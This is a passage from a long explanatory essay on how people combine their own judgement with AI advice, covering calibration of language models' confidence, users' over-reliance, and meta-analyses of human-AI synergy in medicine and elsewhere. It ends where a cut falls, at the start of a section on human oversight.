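Half the participants had read how accurate the AI was, but this barely changed how they revised their estimates. People may not quickly learn from experience how much weight to give an AI either. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy on each task. As people saw its results, they revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule requires. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. For each 10 points higher they rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points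 more accurate at the start of the next.

### When overlap turns help into harm

Amin and colleagues calculated how much evidence a person and a machine must share for the machine's aid to do harm. In their model, the person estimates a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, from many small, equally useful cues, and the machine averages its own set of cues. The overlap is the share of the machine's cues that the person also has. If the machine uses 20 cues and the person has 12 of them, the overlap is 60%.

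The doctor in the model knows how accurate she and the machine are but treats all the machine's cues as new. If S is the number of cues she has without the machine (counting general knowledge as cues too) and A is the number the machine uses, her average squared error is proportional to

1/(S + A) + 2 × overlap × A/(S + A)²

The first term is the error she would have if all the cues really were new, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Without the machine, her error is 1/S. Comparing the two shows that the machine helps her only if

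A > S × (2 × overlap − 1)

If the overlap is below 50%, the right-hand side is negative, so any machine helps, however weak. Above 50%, a weak machine does harm, because the doctor gains less from its new cues than she loses by counting the cues she had already used twice.

In the table's example, general knowledge is worth 100 cues, the doctor has 100 more, and the overlap is 60%. Errors are scaled so that the doctor's error without the machine is 100.

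| Cues used by the machine | Machine alone | Doctor who ignores the overlap | Doctor who allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 167 | 101 | 98 |
| 100 | 100 | 93 | 89 |
| 150 | 80 | 87 | 79 |

The doctor who ignores the overlap does slightly worse with the weakest machine than she would alone. With a machine as good as she is, she does better than either would alone. The strongest machine also helps her, but it would do better without her because she counts some of its evidence twice. The doctor who allows for the overlap always does best. When the overlap is higher (above 75% in this example), the doctor who ignores it never does better than both the machine alone and her own unaided judgement.

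Amin and colleagues conclude that if machines keep improving and people keep ignoring overlap, machines alone will eventually make the better decisions. This assumes that people never learn to account for the overlap and that it stays about the same as machines improve. The second assumption is plausible while machines draw on the same kinds of data, but the overlap could change if they gain new sensors or tests.

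In the model, using the machine raises the squared error of a doctor who ignores the overlap by at most one-eighth, however large the overlap is. Automation neglect also protects her, because if she gives the machine half its proper weight, even a weak machine helps her as long as the overlap is below 75%, instead of 50%. People who distrust machines for no good reason may therefore avoid some of the damage from counting evidence twice, but they also lose much of the benefit when a machine provides new information.

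The actual overlap between a radiologist's information and the AI's is hard to measure. The radiologists and the AI looked at the same X-rays, but each may have noticed things the other missed, so the overlap may be less than 100%. It depends on how much of the AI's information the radiologist had already taken in, which can differ between two radiologists reading the same X-ray.

### Relying too little and too much

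One doctor can make both kinds of error without changing how she treats the machine. Suppose she uses the radiologists' average weights, the base rate is 10%, and she estimates a 30% risk for each of three patients. Suppose also that the machine has already used everything she saw, so its figure is always the right answer.

| Machine's estimate (the right answer) | Doctor's final estimate |
|---|---|
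| 2% | 23% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 60% | 48% |

If her threshold for treatment is 50%, she under-relies on the machine and fails to treat the third patient, who should be treated. If her threshold is 35%, she treats the second patient, whom she would not have treated without the machine. The machine's probability gave her no new information, but she took its agreement as confirmation. This is a form of over-reliance that researchers would miss if they only counted how often people switch to a machine's answer after disagreeing with it.

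With a treatment threshold of 20%, she also treats the first patient, although the machine's 2% risk estimate was well founded. Telling this doctor to trust the machine more would help with the first and third patients but worsen her error about the second. Telling her to trust it less would have the opposite effects.

A doctor who sees only "60%" can't tell whether the machine has already used the findings from her own examination. She would do better if, like the child-protection teams in Colorado, she knew which evidence it had used.

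## How machines express confidence and how people read it

The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment had a probability to combine with their own. A chatbot usually answers a question with a few paragraphs of prose and no probability, although the language model behind it calculates probabilities at every step.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word), choosing one and repeating the process. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give "Canberra" a probability of only 30% as the first word of its reply, because the reply is more likely to begin with "The". A user who saw that 30% would learn very little about whether the answer was right.

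If a user asks the model how sure it is, it writes a number, such as 90%, the same way it writes everything else, and that number need not match the probabilities it calculated for the words in its answer. A user who doesn't ask can judge only by the wording, such as "I think" or "definitely". The probabilities, the stated number and the wording can all imply different levels of confidence, so researchers have to check the calibration of each separately.

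### Word probabilities

Researchers can turn a model's word probabilities into a measure of its confidence in an answer. For a multiple-choice question, they take only the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 100%. If A has a probability of 36% and B, C and D together have 36%, the model's confidence in A is 50%. For an open question, they can collect many answers from the model and count how many have the same meaning.

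A model trained only to predict the next word of a large body of text can be well calibrated when calibration is measured by the meaning of its answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found this even in models with a billion parameters or fewer, which are tiny by current standards. But developers train models further before releasing them as chatbots, and this can damage calibration. Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the one trained on preferences between pairs of answers was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was also more sensitive than the original to how a question was phrased. Both models date from 2023, so these results don't show that further training always damages calibration.

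### Stated confidence

Recent models often state confidence levels that are too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of about 98% on average and was right about 82% of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 nearly matched its accuracy on the easier version of the test, but the model was mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

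GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence in the same range. On the harder version, it gave 118 answers a confidence of at least 90%, and about 22 of them were wrong. It gave only five answers a lower confidence, and four of them were wrong. A user who double-checked every answer below 90% would have caught 4 of the about 26 errors.

Calibration varies widely between models, even among those that are good at the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and state their confidence. The researchers grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The average difference was 12 or 13 percentage points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but 27 points for Gemini 3, the second most accurate model. When GPT-5.2 gave its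 highest level of confidence, the difference was under 1 point.

Even a perfectly calibrated model might not help a user find its mistakes. That requires discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed studies of factual questions and found that AUC, a measure of discrimination, was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. With discrimination that weak, a model that gets 25% of answers wrong would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. A chatbot designed to admit ignorance whenever it should would therefore often refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

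### Wording

Words such as "probably" could still be useful if a model used them consistently, even if they indicated a different level of confidence than they do when people use them. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) tested whether each phrase matched a stable level of internal confidence across tasks. The models did not use the phrases consistently, so a user can't simply learn how much confidence "it is likely that" indicates for a particular chatbot.

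Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's prose might express more confidence than its internal probabilities indicate. Developers train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Also, once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. The researchers have not tested either explanation.

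### Changing an estimate when evidence arrives

A chatbot may also have to revise a probability, as the doctor does after a mammogram. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely, at least before the training that turns them into chatbots. The rule still describes them only roughly. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) gave models evidence from a simulated court case. Large models' estimates correlated moderately with the correct ones, but the models departed from the rule even when the researchers told them to follow it.

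Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise an estimate during a conversation, but concluded that models with suitable tools could already handle complex revisions. Similarly, people who solve the mammogram problem with the formula and a calculator do better than those who answer from intuition.

Models do not necessarily share the human habit of ignoring base rates. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models used base rates fairly accurately in a problem about doctors and nurses. But when given a description of a person who had reasoned the same way, they called that person incompetent and immoral, as people also do. A chatbot might therefore use a base rate in its own estimate and criticise a user for doing the same, so its assessment of someone's reasoning is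 poor evidence of how it reasons.

### "Likely" and "30%"

Even a carefully chosen phrase can mean different things to its writer and its readers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability above 66% and "very likely" for one above 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014) tested these phrases in 24 countries and found that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase reduced the misunderstanding.

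Numbers can also be ambiguous. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% chance of rain tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast means. The correct answer is that rain falls on about 3 in 10 days with similar conditions, but New York was the only city where most people said so. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common reading was that it would rain for 30% of the day, and the second most common was that it would rain in 30% of the area. The forecast doesn't specify what the percentage refers to, and neither does a chatbot's claim to be "90% sure".

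### What users think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how much of a model's internal confidence reaches its users. The study involved 301 Americans and three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

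In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from its word probabilities. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates were further from the truth than the models' own confidence. Their estimates were also much worse than the models' confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, and only slightly better than chance, as these AUCs show.

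| | Model's internal confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The choice of questions probably exaggerated people's overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. The same level of trust might have been about right for an ordinary set of questions. But this can't explain the gap in the table, because the models and users judged the same answers.

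In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations in nine styles. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. People trusted answers more when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The extra words did not help people to spot errors. People's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

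The researchers had assigned the wording at random, so "I am sure" often accompanied an answer in which the model had low internal confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, they kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People using a chatbot whose wording was accurate might learn that its hedges were informative and respond to them more strongly, but the study did not test this.

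Better wording did not help people choose better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, they could keep the model's answer or pick another, and they kept it 82% of the time. When they picked another, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those same cases. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who can act on it, such as by looking the answer up or asking an expert.

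Showing a confidence number has the same limitation. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that people relied on an AI more when it displayed higher confidence, but their decisions were no more accurate. Agarwal's radiologists did have knowledge of their own to add, but on average they gained nothing from the displayed probabilities because they combined the two badly.

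### Questions chosen to make the AI fail

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot gives an answer when it should not. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. These details rarely appear in online text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

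In the first two experiments, people without AI answered "I don't know" or something similar 36% and 44% of the time. When people could consult an AI, the shares were 6% and 3%. Later experiments added financial incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results of the last two experiments.

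| | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": with AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI would have done much better by refusing to answer. In the second row, they were wrong about 76% of the time, so they lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without the AI.

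The AI also made people far more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence without money at stake, average confidence rose from 30 out of 100 without the AI to 76 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that people kept the same threshold but mistakenly believed the AI. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering makes sense if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with the AI and money at stake put their confidence at about 74 on average, so answering made sense by their own estimate.

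Whether participants should have known better depends on how often such advice is right outside the laboratory, which the experiments did not measure. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly relying on a reliable tool, since the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would fail. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered five of the six questions correctly, and all three failed only on the hardest, which asked what vehicle a character drives. If a model were usually right, fewer "I don't know" answers could be an improvement.

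The questions do show, more narrowly, that people could not tell the AI's answers were wrong by reading them, and that some people gave wrong answers where they would have been right on their own. But part of that loss may come from the scoring. The vehicle was a blue Toyota Aygo, and the researchers accepted "a car" as correct but marked the AI's "Fiat 500" wrong, so a vague guess scored better than copying the AI.

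### "Cognitive surrender"

A film detail is hard to check without seeing the film again, but people can check their answer to a puzzle by thinking. In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

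In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. Their confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

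Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over part of a task, as with a calculator. But they classified people by their final answers, so anyone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer counted as having surrendered. Some of them may have reached that answer on their own first, since the chatbot's mistakes were the ones people tend to make unaided. People gave the chatbot's answer in 80 of every 100 consultations where it was wrong. If they would otherwise have done as well as people working alone, they gave only about 27 fewer right answers per 100 because of its mistakes.

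The choice of puzzles also explains why people with the chatbot solved more of them, about 51% compared with 46% for people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. A wrong answer does no harm to someone who would have made the same mistake anyway. On puzzles that most people can solve, the same chatbot would do more harm and have less chance to help.

In a second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not clearly change how often they followed wrong answers. The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation would help. Half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

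| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Solved the puzzle alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved it when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved it when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People became better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, so they were not simply trusting it less. But payment and feedback improved their unaided work even more. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, people in the first group did 12 points worse than they did alone, and people in the second did 19 points worse. The unaided figures come from only one puzzle per person, so the increase from 12 to 19 may be due to chance, but there is no sign that wrong answers became less harmful.

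Payment alone had a smaller effect on the film questions, raising the accuracy of people with the AI by 5 to 7 points. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell from their experiment which of the two mattered more. An employer can easily pay for accuracy, but prompt feedback is harder to arrange. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous may not find out for months whether its answer was right.

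## When a person and a machine together do better than either

Augmentation means that a person does better with a machine than alone. Synergy, also called complementarity, means that the person and the machine together do better than either does alone. Kovach's participants guessed people's ages from photographs. The AI's advice made them more accurate, but they still did worse than the AI, so they achieved augmentation but not synergy.

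If the law requires a judge to decide, a court mainly needs to know whether a score improves her decisions, which is augmentation. If a hospital could let the machine decide alone, it also needs to know about synergy. A company can truthfully advertise that doctors do better with its software even if the software alone would do better still.

### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the main meta-analysis on this question, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Few used generative AI, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

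The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an update on generative AI in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, they pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of those results, from 54 experiments, can be used to test for synergy, because most researchers never measured how well the AI did alone. The table gives the average effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
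|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

These figures are effect sizes, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, +0.53 is a gain of about 5 points and −0.35 is a shortfall of 3.5. Both analyses therefore found augmentation but no synergy on average.

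The 2024 analysis gave some reason to expect more from generative AI. On tasks such as writing or making images, the average effect for synergy was +0.19, compared with −0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options. But the +0.19 came from only 34 results and could easily have been due to chance. The update's average for generative AI is no better than the earlier average for other systems, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so it isn't clearly worse.

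For the update, language models screened about 15,500 records, read the papers that passed and extracted the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked 30 more and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in nearly 10% of all the papers. Smaller experiments also reported larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the +0.53 may be too high.

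The −0.35 may make the pairs look slightly worse than they are. In each experiment, the researchers compared the pair with whichever of the two had scored higher alone. If the person and the AI are about equally good, the higher score is probably partly due to luck, which makes it harder to beat.

The results behind these averages also vary widely. About 94% of the variation in the update's synergy results comes from something other than chance differences between samples, so a hospital can't assume its own result will be close to the average.

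In the 2024 analysis, the best predictor of synergy was which of the two was better alone. When the person was better, the average effect for synergy was +0.46, and when the AI was better, it was −0.54. One experiment used AI that was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. People alone classified 55% of hotel reviews correctly as real or fake, and with the AI they reached 69%, still below the AI's 73%. People alone were right about 81% of bird photographs, and with the AI they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

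In the update, synergy was higher in experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of the task. This is a reason to test such arrangements but weak evidence that they work, because the researchers examined many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that shared one feature often shared others.

### One hundred cases

A person and a machine together can fail to outperform the better of the two, even when each knows things the other does not. Suppose that the machine is right in 90 of 100 cases and the person in 80. The person makes a first judgement, sees the machine's answer and then decides. She keeps her answer in half of the cases where only she was right, and overrides the machine in a quarter of the cases where only it was right.

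| | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| Only the machine right | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Only the person right | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The pair gets 89 cases right. Because of the machine, the person corrects 12 of her own mistakes and gives up 3 right answers, so she gets 9 more cases right than she would alone. But she corrects only 3 of the machine's mistakes and overrides 4 of its right answers, so the pair gets 1 fewer case right than the machine would alone.

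If she wrongly overrode the machine in a tenth of the 16 cases instead of a quarter, the pair would score about 91 and achieve synergy. The pair could score at most 96, by settling every disagreement correctly, and would score 85 on average if it settled them by coin toss.

The person can improve on the machine only in the 6 cases that she alone gets right. If she made all of the machine's mistakes as well as her own, there would be no such cases, and the pair could at best equal the machine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people and machines may share errors because they rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions.

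### Eight patterns and two conditions

The eight figures in the last two columns of the table correspond to what Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call reliance patterns in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Each pattern is one of the eight possible combinations of right and wrong across the person's first judgement, the machine's answer and the final decision.

Suppose that the person never abandons an answer on which she and the machine agree. Campagner and colleagues prove that the pair then achieves synergy exactly when two conditions hold:

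- When the person overrides the machine, she is right more than half the time.
- When she gives up her own answer for the machine's, the machine is right more than half the time.

The proof uses the same counting as the example. The pair's lead over the machine is the number of rescues minus the number of wrong overrides, here 3 − 4 = −1. Its lead over the person is the number of accepted corrections minus the number of right answers she gave up, here 12 − 3 = 9. If the machine is better than the person, only the condition about overrides needs checking, because a pair that beats the machine also beats the person.

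When people abandon an answer they share with the machine, the count has to include those cases. In a study of spinal X-rays, clinicians changed 16 right answers they shared with the AI to wrong ones, and 10 shared wrong answers to right ones. The clinicians and the AI together still did better than either would alone, because the clinicians settled most of their disagreements with the AI correctly.

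These conditions nearly restate the definition of synergy, and they don't explain how to achieve it. But a hospital can use them to work out what to record: the clinician's first judgement, the machine's answer, the final decision and the correct answer once it is known.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. The first three columns of figures in the table show accuracy. The last two, calculated from the researchers' counts, show how often clinicians settled a disagreement with the AI wrongly.

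| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Rejected the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Inflamed lesions in the bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |
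| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
| Lesions in the colon | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |

The clinicians achieved synergy only in the last three studies, where they were at least as accurate as the AI to begin with. In the other four, the AI was better and the clinicians' overrides were wrong more often than right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

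Their own counts suggest instead that clinicians overrode the AI too often. Across the four studies without synergy, clinicians who had been wrong rejected right advice 1,339 times, which was most of the cases where the AI could have corrected them. Clinicians who had been right gave in to wrong advice 169 times. They kept 86% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, so they were still correcting its mistakes.

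In the two bowel studies where clinicians rejected 66% of the AI's corrections, those judging ulcerative colitis achieved synergy, but those looking for inflamed lesions did not, although they were slightly less likely to follow wrong advice. The first group was better than the AI at its task, while the second was worse. A person who is better than the machine should keep her own answer more often than she should change it, so sticking to it usually works. If the machine is better, the same habit makes her reject too many good corrections. This may explain much of the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis without assuming that better people also have better judgement about when to trust the AI.

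The clinicians may have been more reluctant than usual to change their diagnosis because they committed to it before seeing the AI's answer. When clinicians don't commit first, accepting wrong advice could be the larger problem. But clinicians in the study of colon lesions had the highest rate of following wrong advice, 36%, and together with the AI they still did better than either alone, since they also accepted 77% of its corrections. A hospital that tried to reduce automation bias without also tracking rejected corrections could easily make its results worse.

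### Why good probabilities are not enough

A hospital could try to avoid these mistakes by having a formula, rather than the clinician, make the final decision. The formula would turn her probability and the machine's into a yes or a no. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such formula can guarantee that the two together do better than either alone, even if both sets of probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

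Their theorem assumes that the outcome is yes or no, that every error counts equally, and that the formula is fixed in advance and uses only the probabilities. Under these assumptions, a formula never does worse than the less accurate of the two only if it always follows the same one, except possibly when the other is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities or following whichever is more confident will therefore do worse than both in some possible set of cases.

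Here is such a set for averaging, built with the method from Peng and colleagues' proof. A hospital has 32 patients, and anyone whose probability of illness is above 50% counts as ill.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor | Machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 25% | 80% | 52.5% |
| 1 | Ill | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |
| 12 | Ill | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | Healthy | 80% | 25% | 52.5% |
| 1 | Ill | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
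| 12 | Ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |

The doctor is perfectly calibrated. Of the 4 patients she puts at 25%, 1 is ill, and of the 15 she puts at 80%, 12 are ill. The same is true of the machine. Each classifies 28 of the 32 patients correctly. But the average of their estimates is above 50% for every patient, so averaging their estimates would label all six healthy patients as ill and get only 26 right. Following whichever of the two is more confident would get the same 26 right.

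The formula fails because calibration describes all the patients who receive a given number from one source. Four in five of the patients the machine puts at 80% are ill, but none of those the doctor also puts at 25% are. Neither number alone shows this, but someone who had kept records would know that patients in this hospital with that pair of numbers are healthy, and could classify all 32 patients correctly.

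One way around the theorem is to keep records of how the two sets of predictions relate to outcomes. Another is to use evidence known to be independent and multiply the odds, as in the example of the doctor and the blood test. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can generally guarantee such independence between a person and a machine.

A machine could decide every case unless the person was certain that it was wrong, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. But the guarantee holds only if people are always right when they say they are certain. Kahneman felt sure of his judgments about officer candidates, and they turned out to be little better than guesses.

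The theorem is about what can be guaranteed in every possible set of cases, including contrived ones like these 32 patients, so averaging may still work well in most real hospitals. The result also depends on counting right and wrong answers. If a hospital instead measures the squared error of the probabilities, the average can never do worse than the less accurate of the two. A doctor who makes the final decision can also use what she sees of the patient, which no formula based only on two probabilities can do.

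### Learning when to override

If people need to learn where the machine fails, experiments that give them no chance to do so may underestimate what they could achieve. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* to see how many had offered that chance. Only 10 gave participants the right answers during the main task. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases.

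In the 100-case example, the person is right and the machine wrong in 6% of cases. Over 30 cases, she would see about two of these, and without feedback she would not know which they were. She could hardly learn to recognise the machine's mistakes from so few examples.

Berger and colleagues compared results with and without feedback. The table gives the average synergy effect with 95% credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true value given their statistical model.

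| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experiments in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations. When the AI did explain itself, the gap between the groups with and without feedback was large, at about 0.6. An explanation can show a person what the AI is relying on, and feedback can then show her when relying on it leads to mistakes. Without feedback, she can judge the explanation only by how plausible it seems.

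This is a promising hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. The intervals for experiments with feedback all include zero, and the figure of +0.30 comes from only 24 results. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis while allowing for other features one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. This makes it less likely that any one of those features explains the effects, but with 10 papers the analysis can't rule out a combination of differences.

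Feedback alone may also not be enough. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury's study received it after every case and still accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations. People may need many more cases than a short experiment provides, and some visible sign that distinguishes the machine's mistakes from its correct answers, because without one they can't learn to spot the mistakes, however much feedback they get.

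At work, feedback is often late or missing, as it is for bail judges. Hospitals could partly make up for this by having staff practise on old cases with known outcomes, including some that the machine got wrong.

### Whether synergy is the right goal

Synergy is a relative measure, so a pair can achieve it and still perform badly. If a person is right 52% of the time, a machine 55% and the two together 57%, they have achieved synergy but are still too inaccurate to diagnose cancer. This is one of several reasons Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) give, in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, for not judging human–AI decisions by synergy. They also note that an average gain can hide higher error rates for some groups, and that synergy can be measured only after the right answers are known. A doctor therefore can't use it to decide whether to trust the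 machine about her current patient.

Synergy may also take more effort than it is worth. In the 100-case example, the more careful person raises the score from the machine's 90 to about 91.4. If she spends 10 minutes on each case, that is nearly 17 hours of work for 1.4 extra right answers, or about 12 hours each. A hospital might gladly spend that time to avoid missed cancers but not to avoid misfiled letters. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the size of any gain together with the time, attention and training it required.

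A pair without synergy can still be the better choice if some errors are worse than others. The person who scored 89 with the machine corrected 3 of its mistakes and changed 4 of its right answers to wrong ones. If each mistake she corrected was more than a third worse than each one she introduced, the pair did less harm than the machine alone would have, even though the pair was less accurate.

The strongest objection is that, accuracy aside, a defendant may be entitled to a decision from someone who has heard him, can give reasons and will answer for a mistake. A court could reasonably accept 89 right decisions instead of 90 to give him that, just as courts accept more errors when they refuse to hold a bus company liable on its market share alone. In such cases, the court should compare the judge's decisions with and without the score, so augmentation is again the relevant measure.

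Ferrario and colleagues still propose treating a record of synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of making decisions is reliable, alongside evidence about fairness, accountability and how well the results hold up when the machine or its users change. That seems better than demanding synergy everywhere or ignoring it. If a pair consistently does worse than the machine alone, someone should at least have to explain what purpose the person's involvement serves.

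Responsibility can be a good reason to involve a person, but only if the person exercises it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. A judge who weighs the score against what she has heard in court can meet that condition even when she agrees with the score. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it does not meet the condition, and his decisions are exactly as accurate as the machine's.

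## Human oversight: its assumptions, the law and ways to improve it

Governments and professional bodies often deal with the errors of decision aids by requiring a person to review the output. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before it takes effect. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says the ideal is to combine the efficiency of AI with the judgement of an expert, but warns that people do not always review output as effectively and consistently as this approach requires.

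The appeal of the idea is easy to see. In the earlier example of an aid that is right in 95 of 100 cases and a person who is right in 80, a reviewer who settled every disagreement correctly would cut the aid's 5 errors to 1. To get close to that, three things have to be true:

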